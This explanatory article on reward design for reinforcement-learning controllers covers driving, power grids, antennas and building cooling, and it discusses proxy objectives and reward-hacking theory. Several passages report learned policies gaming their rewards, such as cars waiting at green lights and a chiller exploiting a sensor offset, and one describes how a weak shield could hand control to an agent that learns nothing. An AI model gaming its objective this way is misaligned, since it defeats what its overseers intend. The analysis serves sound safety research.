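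Suppose a car moves one metre from the lane centre for five seconds to give a cyclist room. At ten steps a second, an ordinary penalty of 1 point per metre from the centre at every step would total 50 points. If the designer instead sets the potential Φ to minus the distance from the centre, the car loses about 1 point moving out and regains it moving back. With discounting included, the net penalty for the detour is exactly zero. Driving in circles, a common way to exploit a progress bonus, also earns nothing extra.

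The reward for the EXL-50U plasma had almost this form, with Φ equal to minus the distance from the midplane, but it lacked the γ. This term was the entire reward. With the γ, every policy would have received the same score from a given starting point, apart from any potential left at the end of the run, so the algorithm would have had almost nothing to learn.

The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policies for the original reward, including any that people would dislike. If the original reward ranks crashing above staying parked, the shaped reward will too. Researchers call such shaping "safe" because it doesn't change which policies are best, but the car may still endanger people. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. A helpful potential speeds up learning, but a misleading one can slow it down.

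If Φ is the number of kilometres covered and the software doesn't reset it to zero when a run ends in a crash, the car keeps a bonus for the distance it drove, and the cancellation fails. The basic formula also can't penalise an action itself, because Φ depends only on the state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a permanent penalty on steering.

### What else to put a price on

People want a car to do more than avoid crashes and make progress. Knox and colleagues also list travel time, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the vehicle. Reward functions often omit comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues identify nine publications with no comfort term, and two others whose penalty for hard braking could conflict with safety. Some terms also overlap, such as a collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs, which both count damage to the car.

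Even progress is hard to score. The obvious measure, the share of the route completed, gives the same average score to a car that always stops halfway and a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. As commuters, Knox and colleagues would choose the second car.

One suggestion is to express everything in money, as some plant controllers already do. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, based on the value of small reductions in the risk of death. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1, a reward that counted only deaths would break even at one death per 11.6 million km. Injuries, damage and fear would need their own prices.

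All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error. The resulting weights may suit only the algorithm and training time used during tuning. Tuning may also explain why the audit found no catastrophic loopholes, since the designers would probably have noticed and removed them. Only one of the ten papers fully described the reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. Outsiders therefore couldn't have repeated the break-even calculation for most of the papers without writing to the authors.

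### Driving rewards since 2025

The rewards in the audit date from 2020 or earlier. Some newer ones are much simpler, partly because faster simulators let a policy learn from far more experience, so it needs less guidance from the reward.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) began by retraining an earlier policy called Roach. Roach's reward compares the car's speed, position and heading with values from hand-written rules. They found that a car standing at a red light earns the full reward for correct speed, and lights in the CARLA simulator are red most of the time. Some policies therefore learned to wait at green lights for the next red. Many eventually stopped doing this but still approached green lights slowly.

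Their replacement is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor p is 1 in normal driving and lower while the car violates a soft limit, such as the speed limit. T is 1 if the car collides or runs a red light, and 0 otherwise. A collision also ends the run. The whole route is worth 100 points, so a car can't collect more by waiting.

The team compared the two rewards using CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions. They also varied the batch size, the number of samples that the algorithm averages over in each update:

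| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

Policies trained on the Roach reward with large batches got stuck standing still on many routes, because a stationary car still earned the rewards for position and heading. Designers who chose small crash penalties had worried about cars that would not move, but here the rewards for good driving habits caused the problem.

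CaRL reached a driving score of 64 with 300 million training samples. The retrained Roach policy scored 22 with its original settings, and a rule-based planner called PDM-Lite scored 73. CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach but twice as often as PDM-Lite, which drives more slowly and has advance information about the type of dangerous situation ahead.

CaRL's reward still fails the parking test. Under the published formula, a car that crashes halfway along the route scores 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the crash penalty, T, small so that beginner policies wouldn't lose points for starting to drive. A car that crashes therefore loses mainly the points it could have earned on the rest of the route. Ignoring discounting, it loses 51 points at the halfway mark but only 2 when 1% of the route remains, even though the victim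 is hurt just as badly. Jaeger and colleagues correctly point out that the best possible policy completes the route without any infraction, but their trained policy is still some way from that, and the number of points lost in a crash matters for any policy that sometimes crashes.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple instead trained by self-play, in which one policy drives every vehicle in the simulation and learns from all of them. The reward combines terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, obeying lights and stop signs, and limiting acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). It still rewards driving in the centre of the lane, one of the habits from the 2021 audit.

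Each vehicle has randomly chosen reward weights, which the policy receives as input. The policy therefore learns a range of driving styles, and engineers can later make it stricter about red lights, for instance, without the retraining that Ericsson's intent-based controller needed. But its training covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The reward also has no single break-even rate, because each set of weights has its own.

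With the weights set for safety, the simulated cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. That is over three and a half times the average American distance per police-reported crash, and about 120 times the 24,800 km per crash that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite for San Francisco. But every car ran the same policy, and the simulation largely left out the work of interpreting camera and sensor data, so the result mainly shows that cars running this policy rarely have incidents with one another.

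Tests with other kinds of traffic are more informative. In 44,097 short scenes based on real recordings, where simple rules controlled the other vehicles, the policy had 187 collisions. After examining each one, the team judged five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a rule-controlled vehicle swerved into the policy's car or the scene started with a collision already under way. The developers made these judgements themselves, though they published videos of the incidents.

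Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, but Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use it as an example of laborious reward engineering, with nine individually tuned terms. The reward in the 2026 paper is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both papers.

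This reward passes the parking test, since a crash scores −1 and a parked car scores 0. But it breaks even at one successful trip per crash, or one and a half trip lengths per collision if the crash ends the run. The scenes last nine seconds, so that is about 13 seconds of driving per collision. The newest of these rewards therefore still breaks even at a crash rate far higher than the drunk teenager's.

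The trained policies caused collisions much less often than the break-even rate, but still far too often for use on a road. A policy trained on this reward alone caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, or about one every seven minutes, when driving among recorded human traffic that didn't react to it. It sometimes drove through narrow gaps where a person would have waited. A near miss earns the same reward as a comfortable pass, so training did little to discourage this.

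Cornelisse and colleagues then added a penalty for departing from behaviour learned from 30 minutes of human driving:

| Share of scenes with recorded traffic | Reward alone | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions caused by the car | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |

With human data, the car caused two-thirds fewer collisions but left the road more than twice as often. The reward penalises every collision and every departure from the road equally, whoever is at fault. Their total was 3.3% without human data and 3.4% with it, so the reward would barely distinguish the two policies. People might well prefer the policy that used human data, depending on what the car hits when it leaves the road. With three hours of human data, the total fell to 2.8%.

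*SPACeR* (2025), another self-play project, takes its human-like reward signal from a large model of driving behaviour. The paper's reason is that policies that only maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

All these safety results come from simulation. At least one developer of self-driving trucks doesn't rely on the trained policy alone to prevent collisions. PlusAI (2026) says its system generates several possible trajectories and that a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck follows one.

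## Safety limits as penalties, constraints and overrides

Under most of the driving rewards, a car that crashed halfway through a trip gained more from the driving than it lost from the crash. Any limit written as a penalty can fail in the same way, such as the voltage band of a power line or the maximum temperature of a server room. Designers can instead make the limit a constraint that training has to satisfy, or add a component that blocks unsafe actions before they reach the plant.

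### What a violation costs and what it earns

European homes should receive between 207 and 253 volts. In an invented example, a battery at the end of a rural line sells electricity to the grid, which raises the local voltage to 255 volts at full power. The reward is the revenue minus €20 an hour for each volt above the limit, so full power incurs a penalty of €40 an hour. On an ordinary evening, full power earns €30 an hour more than the highest output that stays within the limit, so the policy keeps to the lower output. During a price spike, full power earns €200 an hour more. Exceeding the limit then raises the reward by €160 an hour, so the policy runs the battery at full power and the neighbours receive 255 volts.

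Raising the penalty to €150 per volt only moves the break-even point to €300 an hour. But if the market caps its prices, the designer can calculate the largest possible gain and set the penalty above it.

The shape of the penalty also affects whether the controller stays within the limit. Suppose each extra volt earns €15 an hour and the hourly penalty is €20 times the square of the excess in volts. The reward is then highest at 0.375 volts above the limit. Doubling the weight halves the excess but never removes it, because a squared penalty is almost zero when the excess is very small. A penalty proportional to the excess removes the violation completely once it is higher than €15 an hour per volt.

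In a Japanese study of mobile networks, a penalty worked because it exceeded the largest gain. *Throughput-Constrained Antenna Sleep Management for Saving Power* (Tagyo, Kinsho et al., 2024) simulates a base station that can switch off some of its antennas when traffic is low. The first policy earned reward for saving power and for high average throughput, but it often left individual phones below the operator's target speed. Switching on one more antenna whenever this happened still left a phone below target in about 20% of test cases.

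The team then trained a second policy that sees the first one's choice and can switch antennas back on. Its cost at each step is

0.7 × tanh(n/2) + 0.3 × S

where n is the number of phones below target, and S rises from 0 to 1 as the policy switches more antennas back on. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 and flattens out. For a single slow phone, the first term is 0.32, which is slightly more than the 0.30 it costs to switch on every antenna. At these weights the second policy therefore never gains by leaving a phone below target, as long as extra antennas can help it. Violations fell to between 0 and 1.7% of test cases, and power use stayed close to the best possible.

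The weight needed adjusting for each set-up. With two switchable antennas, violations approached zero only at weights above 0.5. With four antennas and a high target speed, weights above 0.5 wasted power and 0.3 worked best. Because the penalty flattens out, five slow phones already incur 99% of the maximum penalty, so when the policy can't give every phone the target speed, it gains almost no reward by keeping the number of slow phones down.

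### From a limit to a multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second set of scores to the standard model. Besides the reward, each step produces a cost c, for instance 1 if the voltage is outside its band and 0 otherwise. If J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the amount of violation the operator will tolerate. The usual way to train such a policy is to combine the two in a Lagrangian, which *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) writes as

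L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary reward with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The difference is that the algorithm adjusts λ, called the multiplier, during training. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), the adjustment depends on the voltage violations observed so far. A common rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

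where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy violates the limit too much, and falls, though never below zero, while the policy has room to spare.

Suppose the grid operator tolerates one hour of excess voltage a day. The battery's first hour over the limit earns the most and later hours earn less, so that at a multiplier of λ euros per hour, the best policy spends (40 − λ)/10 hours a day over the limit. With η = 5, training proceeds like this:

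| Round | Multiplier (€ per hour) | Hours over the limit | Change to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | +15 |
| 2 | 15 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 1.75 | +3.75 |
| 4 | 26.25 | 1.375 | +1.875 |

The multiplier approaches €30 and the violation approaches one hour. The designer set only the limit, and the penalty needed to enforce it was learned during training. If electricity prices double, a penalty fixed at €30 would allow 2.5 hours of violation a day, whereas further training with the multiplier update would raise the penalty to €60 and restore the limit.

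The multiplier rises only after the policy has broken the limit, so engineers do this kind of training in a simulator or on old records. Once training stops, the multiplier has no further effect, and the finished policy can break the limit again if the plant differs from the simulator.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, measured both the benefit and the expense on a simulated transmission network with 54 generators. Every half hour, the controller decides which generators run and how much they produce. It should avoid overloading the lines, which overheat if they carry too much current, and keep some generating capacity in reserve. One policy earned reward only for low operating cost. Another used the same learning algorithm with a separate adaptive penalty for each kind of violation. The team also tested both policies under stress that they had not trained for:

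| Test | Overload rate, cost only | Overload rate, with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 36% | 6% |
| Line ratings cut to 85% | 49% | 16% |
| Demand 15% higher | 41% | 9% |

The constrained policy also removed all reserve shortfalls, which the other policy had in 7% of evaluations. But it cost £3.50 million a day to run, compared with £1.58 million for the other policy. A simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators first, ignoring line limits, cost £2.89 million, and keeping every generator on cost £4.34 million. A 6% overload rate would still be far too high for a real grid. Pan and colleagues say that good results on their benchmark don't guarantee safe operation outside it.

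Separate multipliers matter when a controller has several limits. *Risk and Anomaly Identification* instead combines all operating limits into one total with a single multiplier. This simplifies training, but the constraint applies only to the total, so a policy can offset a badly overloaded line by avoiding several small voltage errors, just as it could trade one safety limit against another in a weighted sum.

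### All 87.6 hours in one heatwave

The constraint J_C ≤ d limits the expected total of violations but not when they happen. Suppose a care home may be warmer than 26 °C for at most 1% of the year, or 87.6 hours. A policy could spread those hours over the summer, at about an hour each afternoon. It could also use them all in one heatwave, when cooling costs the most and the residents are most at risk. Both policies satisfy the constraint, and the second probably saves more money.

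The same problem arises across space, since 1% of room-hours could be every hour in one bedroom out of a hundred. It also arises with severity if the cost is the same at 27 °C and 35 °C.

Designers can divide the allowance by week, so that a 1% limit allows at most 1.7 hours of violation at a time, or 3.4 hours if the violation runs from the end of one week into the next. They can also set a separate limit for each room and count how many degrees the temperature is out of range as well as for how long. The critic must then estimate violations separately for each limit, and rare violations take many simulated years to estimate well.

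Discounting can loosen the limit further. Researchers often discount violations in the same way as the reward, so a late violation can count for very little. With five-minute steps and the usual discount factor, a policy that stays within the limit on the first day can formally satisfy the constraint even if it violates the limit at the end of the week.

A limit that must hold at every moment therefore needs something that checks every action.

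### Checking actions before they reach the plant

Action masking removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. At the Darmstadt factory, masking enforced the three-hour minimum runtime of the heat and power units. Masking requires a rule and a reliable reading of the present state, but no prediction. If a faulty sensor reports that a unit has run for three hours when it started ten minutes ago, the mask allows the policy to shut it down too early. Masking also can't enforce a limit on something that the action affects only later, such as the temperature of a room.

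A shield checks the action a policy proposes and replaces it if necessary. It needs a model that predicts the action's consequences, or a trusted controller whose action it can use instead. Feghhi, Aumayr and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Antenna Tilt Optimisation using Shielding and Multiple Baselines*, built two shields for antenna tilt and tested them on a simulated network of 21 cells.

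The shield's "state predictor" is a neural network trained on past tilt changes. It predicts the coverage, capacity and quality of the cell after each action proposed by the learning agent or an existing controller. The shield then carries out the action with the best predicted result. With the shield, the learning agent provided service close to that of the existing rules from the start and soon did slightly better, whereas the unshielded agent began much worse than the rules. But the shield chooses between all proposals using these predictions, so a wrong prediction can make it reject a safe action in favour of a harmful one.

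The other design, the K-shield, needs no predictions. At first it nearly always carries out the existing controller's action. It compares the average reward of the latest two episodes with that of the two before, and if the reward has not fallen, it lowers the existing controller's share of decisions by ten percentage points. The share can only fall, and a reward that fluctuates without improving will pass about half the comparisons by luck, so an agent that learns nothing could take over completely after roughly 40 episodes. The published tests didn't explore this weakness. The handover also depends on the reward, so harm that the reward doesn't measure doesn't slow it down.

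Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that the shield can't determine whether an action is safe enough without a safe controller for comparison.

Operators can also write the limits in a formal language. Ericsson's *Symbolic reinforcement learning for safe RAN control* uses temporal logic, which can express conditions on network performance such as "coverage must always stay good" or "poor quality must eventually improve". The software uses the agent's experience to build a simplified model with a finite number of states, checks which actions could break the rules, and blocks them. The check is exact for the simplified model, but the model may be incomplete. If the agent's experience doesn't include a storm knocking out a neighbouring mast, the model may lack that transition, and the software may allow an action that is unsafe after a storm.

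Ericsson's framework for its intent-based controller has a looser kind of override called a guardrail. It intercepts each action and classifies it as safe or unsafe using the outcomes of earlier actions, rules written by an expert, or both. Past outcomes help little with untried actions and become misleading when the network changes. The framework also compares new data with old and starts retraining when they differ, but some unsafe actions may get through before it detects the change. Ericsson describes the framework as an internal proof of concept, not a product.

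### Slowing down near the edge

Control barrier functions come from control theory and limit how fast a system may approach a boundary. The designer chooses a function h(s) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and then allows only actions for which

h(s′) ≥ (1 − κ)h(s)

where s′ is the next state and κ is between 0 and 1. For a tank that must stay below 90 °C, h can be 90 minus the temperature. With κ = 0.2, each step may use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin. At 80 °C, the tank may warm by 2 degrees in the next step, then by 1.6, then by 1.28. It approaches 90 °C but never reaches it. If the policy asks for more heat, the filter gives it the nearest amount that satisfies the rule.

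The filter needs a model of how each action changes the state so that it can predict s′ and apply the rule. Some errors in that model have little effect. If the heater is twice as strong as the model assumes, each step uses two-fifths of the margin instead of one-fifth, and the tank still stays below 90 °C. An unmodelled source of heat is more serious. If it adds 1 degree per step and the policy always selects the most heat possible, the tank settles at 95 °C, where the cooling required by the rule balances the extra heat. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees low, the tank will approach 92 °C while the display shows 90. The filter also relies on the equipment always being able to deliver the correction, which may be impossible if the heater can only switch off and there is no means of cooling.

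Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a related idea to obtain a proof. They start with a linear model of the machine and a simple controller designed for it, and let the learned policy add a correction to that controller's action. From the model they compute a matrix P and define a safety envelope, the set of states with sᵀPs ≤ 1, which lies inside all the required limits. Call this quantity V. Under the linear model and the simple controller alone, V shrinks at every step to at most αV, with α below 1. Part of the reward is the predicted V minus the V that actually follows. If that part never drops below α − 1, the actual V exceeds the prediction by at most 1 − α, so it is never more than

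αV + (1 − α) ≤ 1

and the machine stays inside the envelope.

The proof allows for errors in the linear model, but only if the trained policy meets the condition on the reward at every step. The policy may fail to meet that condition in an untested situation, and then the guarantee no longer applies. The team tested the method on a balancing pole and a four-legged robot, which are much easier to describe with a linear model than a power grid is.

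Overrides can also help the policy learn. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025), a safety layer corrected any action that would have led to an unsafe voltage. The policy trained with this layer earned higher rewards than two policies trained with penalties alone, one of which never stopped having small spikes in violations. Part of this advantage comes directly from the scoring, because the rewards included the penalties.

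*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) studies a different kind of grid control, in which the policy changes how the lines are connected. It reports monthly voltage violation ratios below 0.005, compared with 0.015 to 0.043 without intervention. If the ratio is a share of time, 0.005 still allows 3.6 hours of violations a month. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the safety method and how much from having any controller at all.

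### Cooling two real buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports the most informative live test of explicit limits. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane controlled the machines that chill water for a university campus and for a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The reward was the negative of the energy used. The system handled comfort and equipment safety through 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on measurements such as water temperature.

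The team had considered penalties but found their values "very hard to elicit" from the people who run the buildings. They couldn't guarantee the limits on measurements either, since weather and occupancy are unpredictable. Their controller instead repeats these steps every five minutes:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy every limit on actions.
2. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value of each limited measurement.
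3. The controller discards a combination if its predicted value, plus a margin for disagreement among the ten networks, breaks a limit.
4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a margin for uncertainty. One time in twenty it tries a promising but less certain one.
5. If no combination remains, it returns control to the building's old rule-based controller. Operators can also switch back at any time.

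For three months at each site, the old controller and the learned controller ran on alternate days. The comparison left out the first two hours after each handover and used only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the complex. It kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did.

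Engineers had already tuned the old controller, so savings might be larger in an average building. But savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines have little spare capacity. Both tests took place between warm and cool seasons, so savings over a full summer may be smaller than the tests showed.

As can happen with any filter of this kind, early versions of the project's prediction model ignored the proposed settings and relied only on the current state of the plant, because the old controller had nearly always used the same settings. Such a model predicts the same outcome for every combination of settings, so the filter would keep them all or discard them all. An ordinary test of prediction accuracy didn't reveal the problem. The engineers found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what they knew about the plant. They fixed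 it by giving the model fewer inputs and training it only on data from the new controller's own varied actions.

The 15-minute predictions were also too short for deciding how many chillers to run, since a chiller had to stay on or off for two hours. The team handled that decision with hand-written rules.

In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which kept the main pipe at exactly 45 °F and saved energy without breaking the limit. If the main sensor had instead been faulty and read 2 °F too low, the same behaviour would have kept the water 2 °F above the limit, and no violation would have been recorded.

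### Cooling results since 2025

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from Luo and colleagues as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. But a program that searches 15 minutes ahead with a learned model is close to predictive control, so calling it reinforcement learning is debatable. The often-repeated figure of a 40% cut in Google's cooling energy comes from 2016, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

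In a newer live test from China, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran a controller in a working data centre for a total of 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, across experiments of varying length. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports cooling energy savings of 14 to 21% with no violation of safety or operating limits. Some of the team work for a data-centre company.

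The evidence favors overrides over penalties in cooling, as it does in voltage control. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a study in which a policy first imitated an existing controller, and a separate step then corrected the policy's actions. This combination led to far fewer temperature violations than adding penalties to the reward and still saved substantial power.

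A constraint helps only if the policy has the controls needed to satisfy it. In *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid-cooled computers, a learned controller that couldn't adjust individual valves kept temperatures between 20 and 40 °C less reliably than the standard rules did.

### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Adding constraints or overrides may not protect against problems the designer overlooked. A designer who forgets humidity when writing the reward will probably also forget it when writing the constraints. The antenna shield has this limitation because its predictor scores actions on the same coverage, capacity and quality that the reward already contains, so it does not protect any other measure.

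The experience of Luo and colleagues partly supports the objection. Facility managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they found it very hard to list every limit in advance, which nobody had asked them to do before. Some of the resulting limits contradicted each other, and one was a nested formula of minimums and maximums over several measurements.

Yet the same project shows why limits are often easier to state than trade-offs. A manager who can't say how many euros a degree of overheating is worth may still know that the supply water must not exceed 45 °F. Many limits already exist in equipment manuals, grid codes and contracts. Engineers can check each limit against the records separately and add new ones without reconsidering the rest, whereas adding a term to a weighted reward changes how much every other term counts.

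This works best where there is a real threshold, such as the temperature at which a cable's insulation fails. Comfort worsens gradually, so any single limit on it is partly arbitrary. A controller that minimises energy also tends to run the plant right at the limit, as the 45 °F example shows, while a cautious operator might have kept a degree in reserve. Whoever sets the limit therefore needs to choose a value at which they would be content to run the plant all the time.

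Safety limits that are too strict are easier to find than limits that are missing. Luo and colleagues noticed overly strict limits when the controller had no permitted action left, or when the old controller did something sensible that the new one was not allowed to do, and they worked with Trane to relax them. A missing limit produces neither sign and may even make the energy savings look better, so someone has to notice its effects, such as damp rooms or a worn pump.

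## Why measures left out of the reward get worse

Omitted measures such as indoor humidity or pump wear often get worse because a plant has limited energy, time and equipment to divide among the things people want from it. If the reward omits one of those things, a policy can score higher by devoting fewer resources to it and more to the others, and training favours policies that score higher.

### A factory with 30 units to spend

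In this invented example, a factory divides 30 units of effort a day among output (x), quality (y) and maintenance (z). The owner's true objective is ln x + ln y + ln z, so the first units spent on each are worth a lot and later ones less. The reward is only ln x + ln y. The factory starts out cautiously, with 20 units on maintenance, and training gradually changes the split:

| Output x | Quality y | Maintenance z | Reward | True objective |
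|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 3.22 | 6.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 14 | 14 | 2 | 5.28 | 5.97 |
| 14.9 | 14.9 | 0.2 | 5.40 | 3.79 |

When x and y are equal, moving a small amount of effort from maintenance (z) to x and y raises the reward by 1/x per unit, but the owner loses 1/z per unit in maintenance. The owner gains overall as long as z is larger than x. At (10, 10, 10), the gain and the loss are equal. At (14, 14, 2), the reward rises by 0.07 per unit and the owner loses 0.5 in maintenance. Training still continues in the same direction because the reward is rising.

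The reward can rise by at most 2.20 from its starting value, and the first 63% of that rise also improves the true objective. The factory is worse off than at the start only after the reward has made 91% of its possible gain. A pilot project that ended before then would correctly report more output, better quality and a net benefit. But going from the third row of the table to the fourth raises the reward by 0.12 and lowers the true objective by 2.18.

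The early improvement depends on the starting point. A factory that starts at (10, 10, 10) gets worse from the first step, so omitting a measure is more dangerous in a well-tuned plant than in a wasteful one. Because wear shows up late, a short pilot could look good even while the true objective was falling.

### The omitted-measure theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. Their model makes the following assumptions:

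- The state of the world has L attributes, and people want more of each.
- The attributes share a resource. A function C(s) increases with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy reward depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those.
- An optimiser changes the state gradually and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest value, or raises it indefinitely if it has none.

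If the state settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose maintenance is omitted but settles above its minimum. Cutting it slightly would free some of the resource, and spending that on output would raise the proxy. This contradicts the assumption that the optimiser settles on the best state for the proxy.

The lowest possible value may be tolerable, so this doesn't yet prove serious harm. The main theorem adds the condition that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set.) Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

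The proof starts with all possible states worth at least some level u. One of them has the highest proxy reward. From that state, the optimiser can shift a little from an omitted attribute to a rewarded one and reach a possible state with a higher proxy reward. The new state must be worth less than u, because its proxy reward is higher than that of any state worth u or more. An optimiser that keeps raising the proxy reward eventually pushes it above the first state's, and the states it reaches remain worth less than u for as long as the proxy reward stays above that point.

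In the factory, the reward cannot exceed 2 ln 15, or 5.42, but the true objective falls without limit as maintenance approaches zero. The theorem holds for any incomplete proxy of this kind and any optimisation method that meets the assumptions. A better algorithm doesn't prevent this and may reach the bad states sooner.

NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) lists concerns about whether the results apply to current real-world settings and about how hard the conditions are to understand. Two of the theorem's assumptions are especially doubtful for a plant, because real training stops after a fixed number of steps, often well short of the highest possible reward, and many measures have natural floors. For example, an unheated room gets no colder than the weather allows. The theorem therefore predicts which way an omitted measure will move if it competes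 with the rewarded ones, but not how far.

### Freezing the omitted measures or changing the reward

One remedy in the paper is to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the true objective. In the factory, this leaves 20 units on maintenance and 10 for output and quality. Those 10 are already split in the best way, 5 and 5, so nothing improves. The remedy prevents useful exchanges with the omitted measure as well as harmful ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it's also hard to hold constant a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

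The other remedy is for people to inspect the result regularly and change the proxy or switch the system off. This fails if the optimiser would destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, because it could do so before the next inspection. The paper therefore assumes an efficient optimiser, which takes from omitted attributes only what it can use to increase rewarded ones.

People then need to know which attributes to reward. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the extra resource it uses. In the factory, the sensitivities are 1/x, 1/y and 1/z. Rewarding the most sensitive attributes guarantees an improvement, at least for small changes. At (5, 5, 20), those are output and quality, so the factory's original reward is good to start with. At (10, 10, 10), all three sensitivities are equal and people should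 stop the optimiser.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best state if the true objective has diminishing returns of this kind. In each round, people reward only the most and least sensitive attributes and hold the rest constant. Starting from (5, 5, 20), a first round that rewards output and maintenance splits their combined 25 units equally and gives (12.5, 5, 12.5). A second round that rewards output and quality gives (8.75, 8.75, 12.5). The true objective rises from 6.21 to 6.66 and then to 6.86, close to the maximum of 6.91.

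This works only if people can judge every attribute at each inspection, including the ones they left out of the reward. A monthly review of output and fuel bills, for example, would miss a pump that wears out over three years. The world also has to change little between inspections.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies so good that raising the proxy reward can never lower the true one. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some two policies π and π′ satisfy

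J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is the expected return under the proxy and J₂ under the true reward. Without such a pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. Roughly, omissions are safe in this example if the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any single included room.

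That safety disappears if the robot can clean a room on some days and not on others. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on half of all days. Another cleans the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen every day. The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom gives them 0.5 and 0.4 points a day, but they are worth 0.5 and 1.4 to the owner. (This extension is an illustration, not a case from the paper.)

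The main theorem shows that when a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. The same is true when only policies that score almost the maximum on the proxy are considered, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

The condition is so strict because expected return is linear. It's a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights and later visits discounted. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these visit counts, and a policy's return measures how far it lies in that direction. If two reward functions' directions differ even slightly, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. A policy that can adjust all its probabilities slightly can make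 that change.

The designer's problem is easier when choosing among a finite list of policies, such as five tested controllers. For any true reward, there is then at least one useful unhackable proxy that doesn't just copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small exception when the visit counts of all the policies lie on one straight line. Even outside this exception, the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and finding it still requires knowledge of the true reward.

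The 2026 paper also extends the idea to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality, even with a perfect reward function. For example, a reward that includes repair costs may still favour a policy that is harsh on equipment if the simulator underestimates wear. Exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, and using a finite list of policies doesn't reliably prevent it. The paper derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead a controller can plan while ruling out errors above a chosen size.

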